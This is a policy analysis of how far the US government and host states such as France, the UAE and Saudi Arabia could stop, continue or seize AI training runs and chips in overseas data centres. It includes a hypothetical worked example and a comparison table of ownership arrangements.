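- Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister can serve a national security notice on a telecommunications operator, a term wide enough to include many cloud companies. The notice requires the company to take specified steps, and a judicial commissioner must approve it first. The company may not reveal it without permission.
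- Under the Protection of Trading Interests Act 1980, as in the pipeline dispute, the government could forbid an operator to obey Washington but could not order it to keep a machine running.

Gulf rulers have broad formal powers, and the courts are unlikely to block their use. Saudi Arabia's Basic Law lets the king declare a state of emergency and take urgent measures against a danger to the kingdom. The UAE's constitution provides for martial law. Both texts allow the state to take private property for the public good if it pays fair compensation. These powers would matter most for equipment that an American company owns, such as Amazon's servers in the AI Zone. At a site owned by G42 or Humain, the rulers could simply tell the owner what to do.

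Gulf governments have also proposed giving up some of this authority through "digital embassies". These would let foreign governments and companies keep data and systems in the Gulf under their own national laws, according to *If Compute is the New Oil, War in the Gulf Significantly Raises the Stakes*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

How far a digital embassy would be exempt from Saudi law depends on the agreement. An ordinary embassy is immune from search and requisition under the Vienna Convention of 1961, and the host's officials may not enter without consent. If a digital embassy had the same protection, Saudi officials could not lawfully seize the servers. If the agreement only applied American law to the data, a Saudi court could not demand files, but the building, electricity and machines might remain under Saudi authority.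 Neither version would oblige anyone outside the site to keep supplying power unless the agreement said so.

### American rules that follow the company and the chips

The US government has strong ways to make an American operator obey its orders. *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, an analysis by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, lists export controls, emergency economic powers and the threat of prison. The analysis is about companies that might want to move abroad, but the same threats apply when a host state tells a company to ignore an American order. Microsoft, Amazon and Google also have almost all their AI data centres in the United States, so they would risk far more by defying the US government than by defying any one host state.

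American rules still apply to the chips when they are abroad. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips going into any data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides significant computing power to Chinese companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to stop customers from getting around existing limits by renting chips in third countries. The threshold for significant computing power is equivalent to only about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a model from 2022.

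According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule also covers later transfers within a country and changes in what the chips are used for, even if their current holder took no part in the original sale. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers at this scale have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The US government cannot easily recover chips from a data centre in Abu Dhabi, so its leverage comes mainly from its ability to refuse further exports.

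### What a training run needs

A training run feeds huge amounts of data through an AI model for weeks or months while adjusting billions of numbers, known as the model's weights. Thousands of chips work on it together, and a fault in one can stop the whole run, so the software saves a copy of the run's progress at regular intervals and restarts from the latest copy after a fault.

Meta reported in its 2024 paper on the Llama 3 models that 54 days of training on about 16,000 chips had 419 unexpected interruptions, or about one every three hours. Software handled nearly all of them, and only three needed significant human intervention. At the same rates per chip, a run on 100,000 chips, the number Chavez gives for Stargate UAE's first phase, would be interrupted about every half hour and need significant human intervention about every three days. Newer equipment may fail more or less often.

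A training run is only partly comparable to the Fruehauf trailer order. Once French workers had finished the trailers, Berliet could drive them away without further help from the American parent in Detroit. A training run produces no finished model until it ends, and until then it needs electricity, cooling, working software and someone authorised to fix it. An American parent may control the last two.

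Data centres don't all have to depend on their American suppliers to the same degree, though. Some cloud companies already sell systems that can run with no connection to the supplier, mainly to armed forces and intelligence agencies. A host state could keep a data centre running against US orders much more easily, as France did with Fruehauf's trailer factory, if the account records, encryption keys and spare parts were on site than if every login had to be checked with a server in Virginia. Physical goods can also depend on an American supplier, as John Brown's missing rotors showed in 1982.

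### A worked example: Washington says stop, the host says continue

The following example is hypothetical, since no conflicting orders of this kind are publicly known. Suppose a training run on 100,000 chips in a data centre abroad has two months left. Washington orders the run to stop, perhaps because it considers the model dangerous. The host government, which has paid for early access to the model, orders the run to continue.

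The three sites below are simplified. The Gulf-owned campus resembles Stargate UAE, and the host-run one resembles Humain's AI factories, where the host's own company would own the run. The entries are assumptions about a typical arrangement, not details of actual contracts.

| | American operator's subsidiary in France | Gulf-owned campus with an American operator | Campus that the host owns and runs |
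|---|---|---|---|
| Building | French subsidiary | Gulf company | Host's company |
| Power | French grid | Gulf company and local grid | Host's company and local grid |
| Staff | French employees on site, senior engineers in the United States | Gulf building staff, American operator's engineers | Host's company |
| Passwords | American parent | American operator | Host's company |
| Model weights | American parent | American AI company | Host's company |
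| Software updates | American parent and chip maker | American operator and chip maker | American chip maker |
| What fails first | Access to the computers, within minutes | Access to the computers, or the first fault that software cannot fix | Support and spare parts, after weeks or months |

#### The subsidiary in France

Soon after noon, engineers in the United States end the run and suspend the French employees' accounts. They can do both without help from anyone in France. Anthropic took two models offline the day it received its order in June 2026, and stopping one training run should be no harder.

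If the French government had planned for this, it might have a requisition decree ready by evening. The decree would bind the subsidiary and its employees, but they could not obey it even under threat of prison, because the 100,000 chips would be idle and the employees would be unable to log in.

Over the next few days, France could station police at the site, stop the parent from removing equipment and ask a court to appoint an administrator. But the passwords would be in the United States, and the only usable copy of the weights might be there too. France could threaten the parent's other business in France, which might persuade the parent to lobby Washington for an exemption, but the run would remain stopped in the meantime.

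France would do much better if it acted first. With a day's warning, it could order the subsidiary to give local engineers full control and disconnect the site from its parent. The run might continue as long as those engineers could keep it going. But the parent would probably notice the change in access rights and could end the run before the disconnection.

#### The Gulf-owned campus

Here the host state could react within minutes. The Gulf company's building staff know where the outside cables enter and could cut the connection before the American operator's command arrived. They would not need a decree, because their employer answers to the rulers.

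If the host state's authorities intervened quickly enough, the chips would keep computing. But a system that needed regular authorisation from an outside server would soon stop if that authorisation were withheld. Without that requirement, a computing job might continue for hours, with software restarting it after each fault.

The American operator's engineers on site would then face the same choice as Aramco's managers. If they helped, they might face prosecution at home. If they refused, the host might not be able to replace them in time. On Meta's figures, a fault that needed an engineer would occur after about three days on average, though it could occur in the first hour. Someone who had the right passwords and knew the system well would then have to fix it.

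The host's people might gain access to the computers. CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions* reports that, according to G42 and Microsoft representatives, security at one G42 data centre matched typical American commercial standards. Such measures protect mostly against outsiders, and much less against the building's owner, who has unlimited physical access and a government's help.

Even then, the host might not want to spend two months finishing someone else's model. Without the developer's staff, it might not notice if the training was going wrong, and the final weights might be useless without other software that the developer kept in the United States.

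#### The campus that the host runs itself

Nobody at this site has to obey a US order to stop. Washington can tell Nvidia to end technical support and software updates, and forbid American citizens on the staff to continue working there. But the host's company ignores the order to stop, so it has no immediate effect.

The first week might be just as quiet. A running cluster does not need new software every day, and installing an update halfway through a run can cause problems. Broken parts would be a bigger worry. The company could use its spares, then take chips from less important work, then continue more slowly with fewer chips. Two months is probably short enough for the run to finish.

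Washington could later punish defiance by ordering a halt to Humain's chip deliveries, much as it cut off Dresser France in 1982. According to Chavez, Humain wants hundreds of thousands of chips over five years.

### Stopping a run, continuing it and seizing the chips

Stopping a run is by far the easiest of the three. A host state can cut the electricity to any of these sites, whoever owns them. Washington can stop a run at the two American-operated sites by ordering the operator to end it, so a run there usually continues only while both governments tolerate it. At a site the host operates itself, only the host can stop a run quickly.

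To keep a run going against the operator's wishes, a host state needs the computers, passwords, weights and engineers at the same time, and it may fail if it lacks even one.

Seizing the chips for other work needs less cooperation, because the new user can wipe the machines and install different software. The host would not need the American company's weights, because it could train its own model or run a published one. Its engineers would have to rebuild the system that links the chips together, which could take weeks, and some equipment might have security locks that only the supplier can open. But the host would have time, since nobody could remove 100,000 chips without its permission.

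Washington would probably know that the host had taken the chips, because the operator would tell it. Technology that reports a chip's location, which Redwood Research says Nvidia has built, would add little, because it could reveal a shipment to China but not a takeover that left the chips in the same building. The new November rule would apply if the host then rented the chips to a large Chinese customer. In practice, the likely penalty would again be a refusal to supply more chips.

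The American company could seek compensation under an investment treaty, but only if one covered its investment. The United States has no such treaty in force with France, the UAE or Saudi Arabia, so the company would normally need to have invested through a subsidiary in a country that has one with the host state. Quinn Emanuel notes that the usual remedy is money, not an order to reverse the state's decision. A successful claim might therefore make the seizure expensive for the host state without getting the chips back.

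### The best case for each government

The host's strongest advantage is that it has the land, the electricity, the police and, at some sites, the chips and staff. The United States cannot physically remove anything by legal order, and an operator with billions of dollars of equipment in the host country has good reason to seek a compromise. In late 2024 Transformer, a publication about AI, quoted the researcher Konstantin Pilz making a similar argument, that the more computing power is located outside a country, the less influence that country has over whether people use it responsibly.

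Brookings thinks this leverage could become a long-term problem for the United States. If important parts of American AI development came to depend on sites abroad, a host could threaten to disrupt that work to get its way in an unrelated diplomatic dispute, and moving the work elsewhere would be slow and costly. Because the host could get what it wanted by threatening to stop a run, it might never need to order one to continue.

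Washington could best enforce its orders through the people and supplies that a data centre needs from outside. The people who can log in, the executives who can authorise access and future chip deliveries are mostly within reach of American law or pressure. An American operator can make a cluster useless to the host as quickly as it can suspend an account. AI chips also become outdated quickly, so a host that seized 100,000 of them would hold an asset that was losing value and might have given up access to the better chips that followed.

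In the example's conflict, Washington's case is stronger at the two sites with American operators, where the host would probably lose the run even if it kept the hardware, while the host's case is stronger at the site it operates itself. G42's planned change of nationality would not alter this much, because it would give Washington a legal claim over the company but not the ability to send anyone into the building.

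A host that wanted to keep runs going during a dispute would need to prepare beforehand. It could require that local engineers have full access rights, that copies of the keys and weights stay in the country, and that staff regularly practise running the site without its outside connection. American operators would have strong reasons to refuse, because these arrangements would make their models easier to steal. Washington could also forbid such terms as a condition of supplying chips, although its July 2026 rule gave up the licences it had been using to set conditions in the UAE.
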